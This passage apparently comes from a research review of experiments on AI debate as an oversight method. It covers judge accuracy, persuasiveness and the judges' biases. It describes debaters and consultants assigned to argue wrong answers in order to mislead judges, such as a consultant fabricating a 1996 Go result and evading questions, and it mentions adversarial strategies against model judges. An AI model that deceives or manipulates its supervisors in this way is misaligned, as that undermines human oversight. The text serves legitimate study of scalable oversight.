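The honest side's advantage grew when debaters were selected for persuasiveness. If that advantage came only from the models' reluctance to lie, selection should have reduced it by weeding out concessions and half-hearted arguments. This reasoning is fairly good for versions of one model that differ only in the number of drafts. It is weaker across models, since GPT-4-Turbo may have had more training in honesty than GPT-3.5-Turbo as well as more ability. Best-of-16 also can't show how well a model would lie if trained to, because it only chooses among arguments the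 model already writes. Radhakrishnan trained debaters at Anthropic in 2023 and found no strong effect of their skill on judge accuracy, and researchers at NYU later returned to the problem with trained debaters.

The choice of questions also favoured the honest side. The team kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous. The experiment needed a reliable answer key, but this filter meant the story nearly always contained good evidence for the correct answer. Better debaters might not have helped the judge as much on questions where the evidence was thin or divided.

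### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the judge gained from quotations and how much from argument. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, with best-of-16 selection. Debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or, as in the main experiment, both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

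Adding prose to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate. The researchers think this happened because any prose makes it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead. They still used prose with quotations in their main experiments because people would find it more natural to read.

People also judged better with snippets alone than with snippets and arguments in NYU's 2022 single-turn study, even though that study differed from this one in almost every other respect. Like the earlier study, this one had no quotations from a neutral party, so it cannot show how much the opposition itself contributed.

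The finding may also help explain why more skilled debaters led to more accurate judges. Within each model family, debaters that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotes than debaters that wrote a single draft. GPT-4-Turbo, the most persuasive model, used few invented quotations. Judges may have done better with stronger debaters mainly because the quotes showed them more of the story, rather than because the debaters reasoned better. An experiment that varied skill while holding the amount of quotation constant could test this, but the team did not run one.

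The result with arguments alone is the most relevant to questions without a source text. A dishonest debater who does not have to quote can make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge cannot check it. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect useful forms of debate to rest on evidence that a judge can verify, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. They also note that some of a stronger model's knowledge may be hard to cite, and quotation does not help with that.

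### The dispute over the abstract

When the paper came out in February 2024, its abstract stated that "debate consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". In an online discussion, one critic who liked the paper objected that this was too general. The experiments covered a single dataset, and the debaters' advantage was that they could read a text the judge could not. Future systems might be more capable than their supervisors, which could make debate work quite differently. The critic also knew of negative results on other tasks, and thought readers should take the paper as a case where debate worked well, not as a sign that it would work on any interesting task.

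Khan and colleagues report their negative results in an appendix. Before turning to QuALITY, they had tried debates in which GPT-4 was both debater and judge and had no extra information in either role. On nine of ten standard tests, the judge did worse after a debate than the model did by answering alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers also tried debates with GPT-4 as the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Claude 2 did no better after these debates than it did by answering alone.

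They offered several explanations. A judge who already knows something about the question can ignore the debate, and a weak judge may be unable to weigh the arguments at all. On GPQA's hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively. On tests such as MMLU, it was hard to argue convincingly for wrong answers, and models tended to concede. QuALITY avoids many of these problems because a long story usually contains lines that seem to support either answer.

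One of the researchers replied that the criticism was fair and that they would add a qualification to the abstract. He did not regard the negative results as strong evidence against debate, since the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models. But he agreed that the link between debater skill and judge accuracy had been tested only on QuALITY, and said he would like others to test it elsewhere. He said he would count it against debate if a future, much stronger model argued both sides and GPT-4, as the judge, still did no better than it could by answering alone.

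The revised abstract begins the disputed sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task". It also says that the judges lack information "but are otherwise as capable". Another participant wanted the title changed too, since "leads to more truthful answers" sounds like a general law and "led to" would have described what happened. The original critic thought the title was acceptable because titles have to be short, and it did not change.

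## The same debates judged by people and by models

Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo that used best-of-16 to select their arguments. People and GPT-4-Turbo both judged more accurately in debate than in consultancy, but people were better judges in both formats.

| What the judge saw | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive judge) | 60% | 48% |
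| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story (expert judge) | At least 89% | 92.5% |

QuALITY's untimed readers answered 89% of hard questions correctly. Khan and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

Debate raised accuracy over the naive level by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. GPT-4-Turbo's 54% accuracy under consultancy means that it sided with correct consultants only about 8 points more often than with incorrect ones. For people, the difference was about 56 points. Debate had a bigger lead over consultancy with the model judge (22 points, against 10 with people) because the model was so bad at judging a single consultant.

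One of the paper's main findings is that "weak judges can supervise strong debaters". The judge and the debaters were all GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge was weaker only in that it had not read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model's accuracy without the story and its accuracy with it.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

The team hired 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second, they judged 24 hard questions about the science fiction stories without seeing the answers. The team then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations it rated as low quality, which left 21 judges.

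Selecting judges by accuracy would have required an answer key, which a real supervisor would not have. Agreement is a good substitute only if the majority is usually right, since judges who all fell for the same trick would agree with each other. The team later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. Still, the 88% accuracy came from a selected and practised group that had made more than 2,000 judgments in trials before the final test.

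The final test had 47 questions, each about a different story. Judges saw each question once, in one of four formats: debate or consultancy, either with a finished transcript or with the judge able to comment or ask questions between rounds. In the finished consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. The software generated a new transcript for every judgment, so two people who judged a debate on the same question read different debates.

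The 21 judges made 953 judgments. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions live (p = 0.048). However, 47 questions are a small sample. For a model judge, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about six points from the choice of questions alone. The earlier trials, which used other questions and various versions of the debaters, support the human result. Human accuracy with finished debates was between 86% and 92% in all of them, and it was higher with debate than with consultancy in every trial that included both.

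The human naive figure is less comparable because it comes from a separate test with 24 other questions. If those questions were harder to guess, the 28-point gain for people is somewhat too large.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong judgments to find the causes. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not respond adequately to its opponent. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. With better debaters, people might therefore have scored above 88%. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This was also the main cause of error in NYU's human consultancies.

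### Weaker models as judges

The team also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same tournament transcripts as GPT-4-Turbo, and both were worse at telling strong debaters from weak ones. In the most lopsided match between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, GPT-4-Turbo as judge picked the stronger side 82.9% of the time, compared with 75.7% for Claude 2.1 and 71.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was also the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill.

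In an online comment, Valentine, who ran the human experiments, summarised the results on the small set of questions used with people. He wrote that debate "massively beats baselines" with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, helps Claude 2.1 only slightly, and gives "no clear signal" with GPT-3.5. He added that the team had tried judges weaker than GPT-4 many times and "didn't get anywhere with them". On a larger set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy with all three judges, but its advantage grew with the judge's ability.

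People and models also seem to differ in what persuades them. In a further test with 519 judgments, people judged debates by two debaters less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, which model judges had rated at 141. The two were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated at 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated at −60. That difference predicts that Claude would win about 69% of the time, but human judges did about equally well with both, and worse than with GPT-4-Turbo. A debater's rating from model judges may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on people.

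GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round of debate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. Khan and colleagues think that weak judges cannot weigh a growing number of arguments against each other. They also attribute the decline to the honest debaters, who repeated old quotations and missed better ones, so later rounds added more claims without much new evidence. Consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, possibly because repeated questioning made the judge less willing to believe the consultant.

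In debates, questions from the judge did not improve accuracy. People did equally well with and without them, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions between rounds. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The error analysis suggests a reason. Honest debaters ignored a judge's question in only 5% of the errors, but they often failed to find the decisive quotation, and a judge who has not read the story cannot know which passage to ask for. The opposing debater has read it and is already looking for weak points, so the judge's questions may add little.

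*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports similar findings from 2026 for code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change judges' performance, and questions from the judge had no significant effect in preliminary runs. In the two model pairs where debate did not help, the judge checked far fewer claims once a critic joined, and it summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony.

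### Biases in model judges and what reduced them

To measure the judge's preference for longer arguments, the team ran a small tournament with versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Longer arguments were clearly more persuasive. This effect had already misled the researchers, because critique-and-refinement seemed to improve arguments when it made them longer. To correct for it, the researchers limited each argument to 70 to 150 words. The limit keeps length from deciding a match, but the judge still prefers longer arguments, so a developer who trained debaters without such a limit could expect them to become long-winded.

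Model judges also changed their answers when the two options swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected, while in debates GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to order as people were. Khan and colleagues therefore had model judges read every transcript in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks option A is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50%. Averaging makes the accuracy figures fair, but it does not make any single judgment more reliable. When GPT-4-Turbo's answer depended on the order, its confidence was lower on average, but in about a quarter of these cases it was still more than 98% confident.

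The third problem was that judges believed quotations the software had marked as unverified. The team tested this by changing the labels in finished debates on 150 questions. With an early prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed the same even when every quotation from one side was marked as unverified. The team then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy rose when the dishonest debater's quotations were marked as unverified and fell when the honest debater's were. Following the labels helps only when they are right, and in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, harmless copying errors had caused quotations in a correct argument to be marked as unverified.

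Taking a majority vote over three judgments by GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy in debate by 4 points, a 19% reduction in errors. More votes brought no further gain. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. If the three judgments had been independent, it would have reached about 89%, so the model was evidently making many of the same mistakes each time. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, which can happen because a majority vote reinforces errors that the judge makes most of the time.

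Pooling human judgments worked better than pooling repeated votes from one model. When the team gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, reaching 98% with six votes. But each person had read a different debate on the question, whereas the model's repeated votes were only new readings of the same debate. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the human gain came from correcting judges' mistakes or from giving the honest side several chances to find the right quotation.

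### Confidence

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, a supervisor could accept their confident judgments and send the rest for further checking. In debates with finished transcripts, dropping human judgments below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was much less useful than that of the human judges. The researchers had the model read the transcripts that people had judged and took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. It was consistently overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. Debate still gave better results than consultancy at every confidence threshold, but even the model's most confident judgments were not very accurate, particularly in consultancy.

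The two measures differ in ways that exaggerate the contrast. People could answer only in steps of 5%, up to 95%, so someone who was certain had to report some doubt. The model had no such limit, and it had to answer with a single letter without first writing out its reasoning.

The team first showed the human judges a score that rewarded accurate confidence, but many concluded that they could maximise it by always claiming the highest confidence possible. The team removed the score and had everyone complete a one- to two-hour online calibration course. In his 2024 talk on debate research, Michael described the resulting judges as reasonably calibrated, or at least "not overconfident". The judges in his own 2023 experiment had been overconfident when they were nearly certain, as were the participants in two-sided debates about COVID-19 in 2025. Underconfidence therefore seems to be a feature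 of this group and its answer scale, and other human judges may not share it.

### NYU's transcripts with model judges

In the experiments so far, models wrote the arguments for both human and model judges. The team also had a GPT-4 judge read NYU's human debates and consultancies, the reverse of NYU's experiment with GPT-4 debaters. Valentine reported in a comment, without figures, that the model was more accurate with debates than with consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more often on debates.

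This is some evidence that debate's advantage does not depend on the debaters and judge having the same kind of mind. But NYU's debaters were writing for people and could not exploit a model's weaknesses. Valentine expected that debaters who knew their judge was a model would try "a lot of weird adversarial strategies", and he would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. He did not think this would be strong evidence against debate, because models at the time were far more vulnerable to such attacks than people.

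When the team trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on the same transcripts, training on the correct answers helped but training on the human judges' reasoning did not, perhaps because people's written explanations leave out much of what led them to an answer. The method that worked is harder for a supervisor to apply because it requires questions with known answers.

### Judges who already have an opinion

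Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 in their 2025 study because judges were likely to have opinions about them, whereas few have opinions about characters in an obscure science fiction story. Experts had checked the truth of all 121 claims against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o had access to reference sources when it argued, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

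Because judges answered both before and after each session, the study shows where debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy came from.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the mainstream group because consultancy made them less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. People who generally trust experts may be more easily misled by a consultant that sounds like one, though the study did not test this.

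Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

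Model judges did as well as people in this study. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 70.7%. Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points less accurate in consultancy, which again suggests that models have particular trouble with a single adviser. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when it took on personas based on the human participants, including their views about the pandemic, and to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. It is unclear why a model playing a person with mistaken beliefs should be more accurate than that person or than the same model without a persona. Models can also draw on their training when judging claims about COVID-19, which they could not do with the stories, so these figures partly measure what the judges already knew.

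The study also found that people and GPT-4o without a persona gave the same answer in 67.9% of cases with debate and 52.2% with consultancy, the same pattern that Valentine had described. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree in about 58% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher agreement with debate suggests that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same claims, which would make the model less useful as a second opinion than its accuracy suggests.

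### A comparison with newer models

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, is less favourable to model judges. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, rounded to whole percentages, for judges whom the researchers did not tell to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
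| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the models, only the gain by GPT-5.2 and the loss by Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The larger models were still far more accurate than people after debate, because they already knew most of the answers. This left them little room to improve, so the table is little evidence of how they would judge questions they couldn't already answer. People began below 50% because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half held a false belief about the topic. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%, a rise about half as large as their actual gain.

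To put models in a similar position, Carro and colleagues told them to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. The larger models then started at 50% to 54% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points from debate and GPT-4o about seven, both significantly, but the other three hardly changed. The title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgments is therefore too broad. It is also hard to tell whether the models that didn't improve judged badly or were just following instructions, since a model that keeps a false belief after the debate is doing what it was told. Debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% when it was told to hold false beliefs, though debate had helped it when it had no such instructions.

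The study also tested groups of judges. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before debate and 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), although the percentages are consistent with only 72 group decisions. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate. No voting scheme gave model judges a significant gain from debate, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mainly because majorities that had been right changed their answers. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58% to 64% with discussion, perhaps because different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

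## Google DeepMind's test with weaker models as judges

In most of the experiments with QuALITY, the judge needed help mainly because it had not read the story. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought this test was too narrow. In a paper released in July 2024 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they pointed out that researchers had studied debate between language models mainly on one reading task, with a judge artificially limited to short quotations. Future AI systems will probably also be better than their supervisors at mathematics, logic and much else, and a supervisor cannot close that gap just by reading a document. The team therefore ran debates on nine tasks, mostly with judges that were weaker models than the debaters.

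### From a hidden text to a weaker judge

When the judge is the same model as the debaters and lacks only the text, the experiment tests whether two opponents will bring out the relevant evidence, which the judge could understand if given it. When the judge has the whole problem but is worse at solving it, the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal, so the experiment tests whether their arguments can lead the judge to an answer it would not have reached alone.

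The comparison with direct question answering, in which the judge answers with no debater or consultant, matters much more here than it did with QuALITY. A judge who hasn't read an obscure story can do little better than guess, so almost any quotation helps, but a judge given a mathematics problem can try to solve it alone. If it gets 80% right alone and 80% right after a debate, the debate has added nothing, even if consultancy would have lowered its accuracy to 65%.

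The study combined the two kinds of gap in every possible way.

| | Reading tasks with a hidden text | Tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is the same model as the debaters | Information gap | No gap |
| Judge is a weaker model | Information gap and capability gap | Capability gap |

The test isolates the capability gap only when the judge is weaker than the debaters and can see all the information they have. This is the situation that originally motivated debate.

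### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests and reduced them to two options where necessary.

| Type | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, text hidden from the judge | QuALITY | Science fiction stories |
| | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text |
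| Nothing hidden | GPQA | The same kind of science questions without the explanation |
| | MMLU | High school and college questions on many subjects |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| | GSM8KQA | Mathematics and coding |
| | PrOntoQA | Logic |
| Multimodal, nothing hidden | MMMU | College-level questions with images |

GSM8KQA uses school word problems, such as how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The two options are short programs, and the judge has to decide which one computes the right answer. The team had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write 32 programs for each problem, ran them all, and kept one that gave the right answer and one that didn't. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the judges, so on this task it had to recognise the kind of mistakes it makes itself.

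The two versions of GPQA allow the closest comparison between an information gap and a capability gap, because they differ only in the hidden explanation. But the explanation also makes the dishonest debater's job unusually hard. An expert wrote it to show why the correct answer is correct, so the dishonest debater must draw evidence from a text that supports the other side.

In the main experiments, the debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Of these, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the judge on the multimodal task was always the same model as the debaters, and the task tested neither kind of gap.

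Debates had three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. For each speech, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive one. In consultancy, the judge questioned one consultant over three rounds. The team ran every consultancy question twice, once with the consultant assigned to each answer. For direct question answering, the judge saw only the question and the two options. On the reading tasks, the team also tested each judge as an expert judge, with access to the text.

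### A question about bile ducts and a question about a cat

One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters had read the hidden text, an encyclopaedia article. Alice, who had to defend "yes", quoted its statement that the common bile duct begins where the cystic duct joins another duct from the liver. She argued that the cystic duct is therefore part of the bile duct, and so the same thing. Bob quoted more of the same passage and replied that if two ducts join to form a third, neither of them is the same as the third.

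A judge who has never heard of a cystic duct can settle this from the one sentence, without trusting either debater's account of the anatomy. It hardly matters which debater quotes the sentence.

Each PrOntoQA question gives the judge a set of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". If the set also includes "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are not herbivorous", the conclusion follows in two steps. The correct option is a full chain of such steps, and the team made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in the chain. Since the judge already has all the statements, quoting them gives it no new information. The honest debater can point to the step in the wrong option that contradicts the statements, but the judge still has to check that step.

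Even a strong judge often failed to do this. Kenton and colleagues read twelve PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater had argued badly. The losing side had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge had not used it. By contrast, in the QuALITY debates that people judged for Khan and colleagues, errors most often occurred because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Twelve transcripts are a small sample, but they suggest that when nothing is hidden from the judge, debaters have less trouble finding the right point than getting the judge to see that it is right.

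The team also read twelve wrong judgments on TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer, so these errors reflect flaws in the test questions more than in debate. In two, the honest debater argued poorly. In another two, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and one could not be decided without outside information.

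### Accuracy with assigned roles

Kenton and colleagues plot their accuracies with confidence intervals but don't list percentages for each task, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The table compares judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy in direct question answering without the text. It counts a difference only if it was significant at the 5% level.

| Judge | Reading tasks | Mathematics, logic and other text tasks with nothing hidden |
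|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the reading tasks, Khan and colleagues' result with QuALITY held for other texts and models. Debate gave higher accuracy than both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, for which debate was no better than direct answering. However, all four judges, including Gemma 7B, did best when they read the text themselves. Gemma 7B could therefore use the information in an article, but apparently not when it came through two debaters.

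When no information was hidden from the judges, debate clearly outperformed only consultancy. GPT-3.5 was the only judge that did better after debate than alone, and that result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing four judges, which requires a p-value below about 0.0125. On the multimodal task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). A single task had only 128 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of up to about 7.5 points. The test could easily have missed small benefits on individual tasks.

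Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges and conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all when nothing is hidden from the judge. They set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro because it is no weaker than the debaters, which is reasonable given the design. They also set aside Gemma 7B because it is probably too weak to learn much from a debate. This is less convincing, since the main reason to think it too weak is that debate didn't help it. The gap between Gemma 7B and the debaters was also the largest in the study, and debate is supposed to work when the gap is large. If judges need a minimum level of ability to use debates, supervisors need a way to find out in advance whether they have it.

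Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone. It would have done just as well as before if it had ignored the debate. But the debate always includes a case for the wrong answer, written to persuade, which the judge would not have come up with by itself. If the judge already knows the answer, this case can do more harm than the honest debater can do good.

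The team suggests another explanation for the weak results. Developers train models largely to answer questions, and they choose between training methods using tests of direct question answering. Judging a debate is a less familiar task, so the comparison may underestimate what a judge with suitable training could do. Anthropic's 2023 experiment gives this some support, since training made its judge more accurate. However, that experiment used a hidden text, and the DeepMind team didn't train any judges.

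### How much does beating consultancy mean?

The abstract states that debate outperformed consultancy "across all tasks", but the evidence is weaker for the multimodal task. The main text says that consultancy was significantly worse than the other methods on that task, while an appendix says that the p-value for the difference between debate and consultancy was not low.

Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When no information was hidden from the judges, both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after debate than alone, and worse still after consultancy, so debate's lead over consultancy means only that it lowered their performance less.

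The instructions may have added to the difference. The printed prompt for consultants describes winning as the main objective, "not absolute honesty", and the prompt for debaters has no such line. This could have made dishonest consultants more likely than dishonest debaters to try to mislead the judge. The team did not test the line's effect.

Consultants arguing for a false answer did not always persuade the judge. In one consultancy, on a TruthfulQA question about when a computer program first beat a professional Go player, the consultant claimed it happened in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named a program called Handtalk but no opponent, and blamed the lack of detail on poor records. The judge took the evasion as a sign that the claim was false and chose the other answer. A supervisor who doesn't know the subject can sometimes catch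 a lie by asking for details that a truthful expert should have.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), other researchers have criticised consultancy with assigned answers as a baseline and proposed measuring how much a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge. By that measure, a method that leaves accuracy unchanged could still be useful if it made honesty the better strategy for the supervised model. In DeepMind's results, debaters were generally more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, which is some evidence about how much debate rewards honesty.

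### More rounds, better drafts and stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues varied several parts of the design to see which mattered. Debates with one round gave about the same accuracy as debates with three. Picking the best of four drafts did not help the judge noticeably more than using the first. Having debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time did not change the results significantly, even though taking turns let the second speaker answer the first speaker's final argument without facing a reply. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't help consistently either.

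The team calls the results on rounds and drafts mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Selecting persuasive drafts is an easier substitute for training debaters to persuade, so a developer would hope it helps the judge. Additional rounds are supposed to let honest debaters expose lies. Models trained on many debates might make better use of both, but these debaters had no such training.

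Asking the judge to reason in writing before it answered tended to lower accuracy or make no significant difference, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that a weak judge that works through the problem itself makes less use of the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own. If so, a supervisor who has the judge rely on the debaters' reasoning may get more accurate answers, but the judge will be easier to mislead.

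To study persuasiveness, the team compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with four drafts. They debated each other using only opening statements, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The team calculated Elo ratings with the same formula as Khan and colleagues, but divided the difference in ratings by 500 instead of 400. The two scales therefore differ, and a 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 61% in this study and 64% in theirs.

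On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and accuracy depended less on who was debating. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges on reading tasks rely more on the debaters because they have no other source of information. They conclude that the stronger link between ratings and accuracy found earlier may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

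The honest side had an advantage with all five debaters, but the advantage grew only slightly with persuasiveness, and only on the reading tasks. The abstract on the conference website is more optimistic and states, without limiting the claim to reading tasks, that stronger debaters have a larger advantage when they argue for the correct answer. One of the main reasons to expect such an effect is that debaters can refute each other, but the tournament could not test this because the debaters wrote only opening statements.

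### When the model chooses its own answer

A real AI system argues for the answer that its training has made most likely, not one chosen at random, and a supervisor has to decide whether to reward it. If the answer is wrong but the explanation is persuasive, the supervisor may reward the mistake. To study this risk, Kenton and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had published the idea in March 2024. They added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and an opponent has to defend the other.

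For this, the team reused existing sessions instead of running new ones, which saved a great deal of computation. It first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, including the text on reading tasks. It then selected the consultancies in which the consultant had been assigned the answer the model gave. In each debate, it treated the debater with that answer as the protagonist. Because the model had been told which answer to defend in all these sessions, the experiment doesn't show how it would argue if it were free to choose.

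Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the multimodal ones. In open consultancy, the consultant was about equally convincing to judges whether its choice was right or wrong. If a judge accepted 90% of the consultant's answers in either case, it would accept a wrong answer on about 14% of the other text questions, where nothing is hidden from the judge and the consultant is wrong 16% of the time. Training on such judgments would reinforce almost all of the model's mistakes.

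With an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting the protagonist's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how often the protagonist is right. If it is right on a share a of the questions, and the judge accepts a share c of its correct answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

judge accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

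Introducing an opponent lowers both c and w. Accuracy rises only if w falls by more than a/(1 − a) times as much as c. At 88% correct, this ratio is about 7.3, so the judge must gain more than seven points on wrong answers for every point it loses on correct ones. The ratio is about 5.3 at 84% and 2.4 at 71%.

This helps explain the mixed results for overall accuracy. On reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. A developer who only wanted correct answers would often have been better off accepting the model's answers. But a developer who uses the judgments for training may care more about the wrong answers, since approving them rewards the model for bad arguments. The paper does not establish how many correct answers a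 developer should be willing to reject to avoid approving wrong ones.

Judges also spotted wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen the answer than when the team had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because a model tends to choose wrongly on hard questions, whereas the team also assigned wrong answers on many easy ones. Tests with assigned answers may therefore overstate how well judges notice a model's real mistakes.

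Even in open debate, the opponent had to argue against the protagonist when the protagonist was right, which was most of the time. The team suggested that future work let both debaters choose their positions freely, even if they agreed with each other.

### Limits of the 2024 study

Kenton and colleagues stress that they only prompted existing models and did not train them to debate. The theory of debate is about debaters that have learned through training which strategies win in front of the judge, so the study is at best indirect evidence about how debate would work as a training method. As in the earlier experiments, the models' training in honesty may also have weakened the dishonest side. The team suggests repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

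Replacing people with model judges made experiments cheaper and faster. The study involved about five million calls to language models, which would have been impossible with human judges. But the results do not show how people would judge these debates. A person and Gemma 7B may both know less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, yet the person could be much better at following a proof or noticing that a debater has dodged a question. The debaters were also far from superhuman in many respects, and it is uncertain whether people could follow arguments from superhuman systems.

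Models may also have seen some of the questions and answers from well-known tests during training. This would help them most when they answer directly, making debate look less useful than it is on new questions. It can't explain everything, though, since no judge could have memorised the answers to questions it still got wrong.

### Tests with newer models, 2025 and 2026

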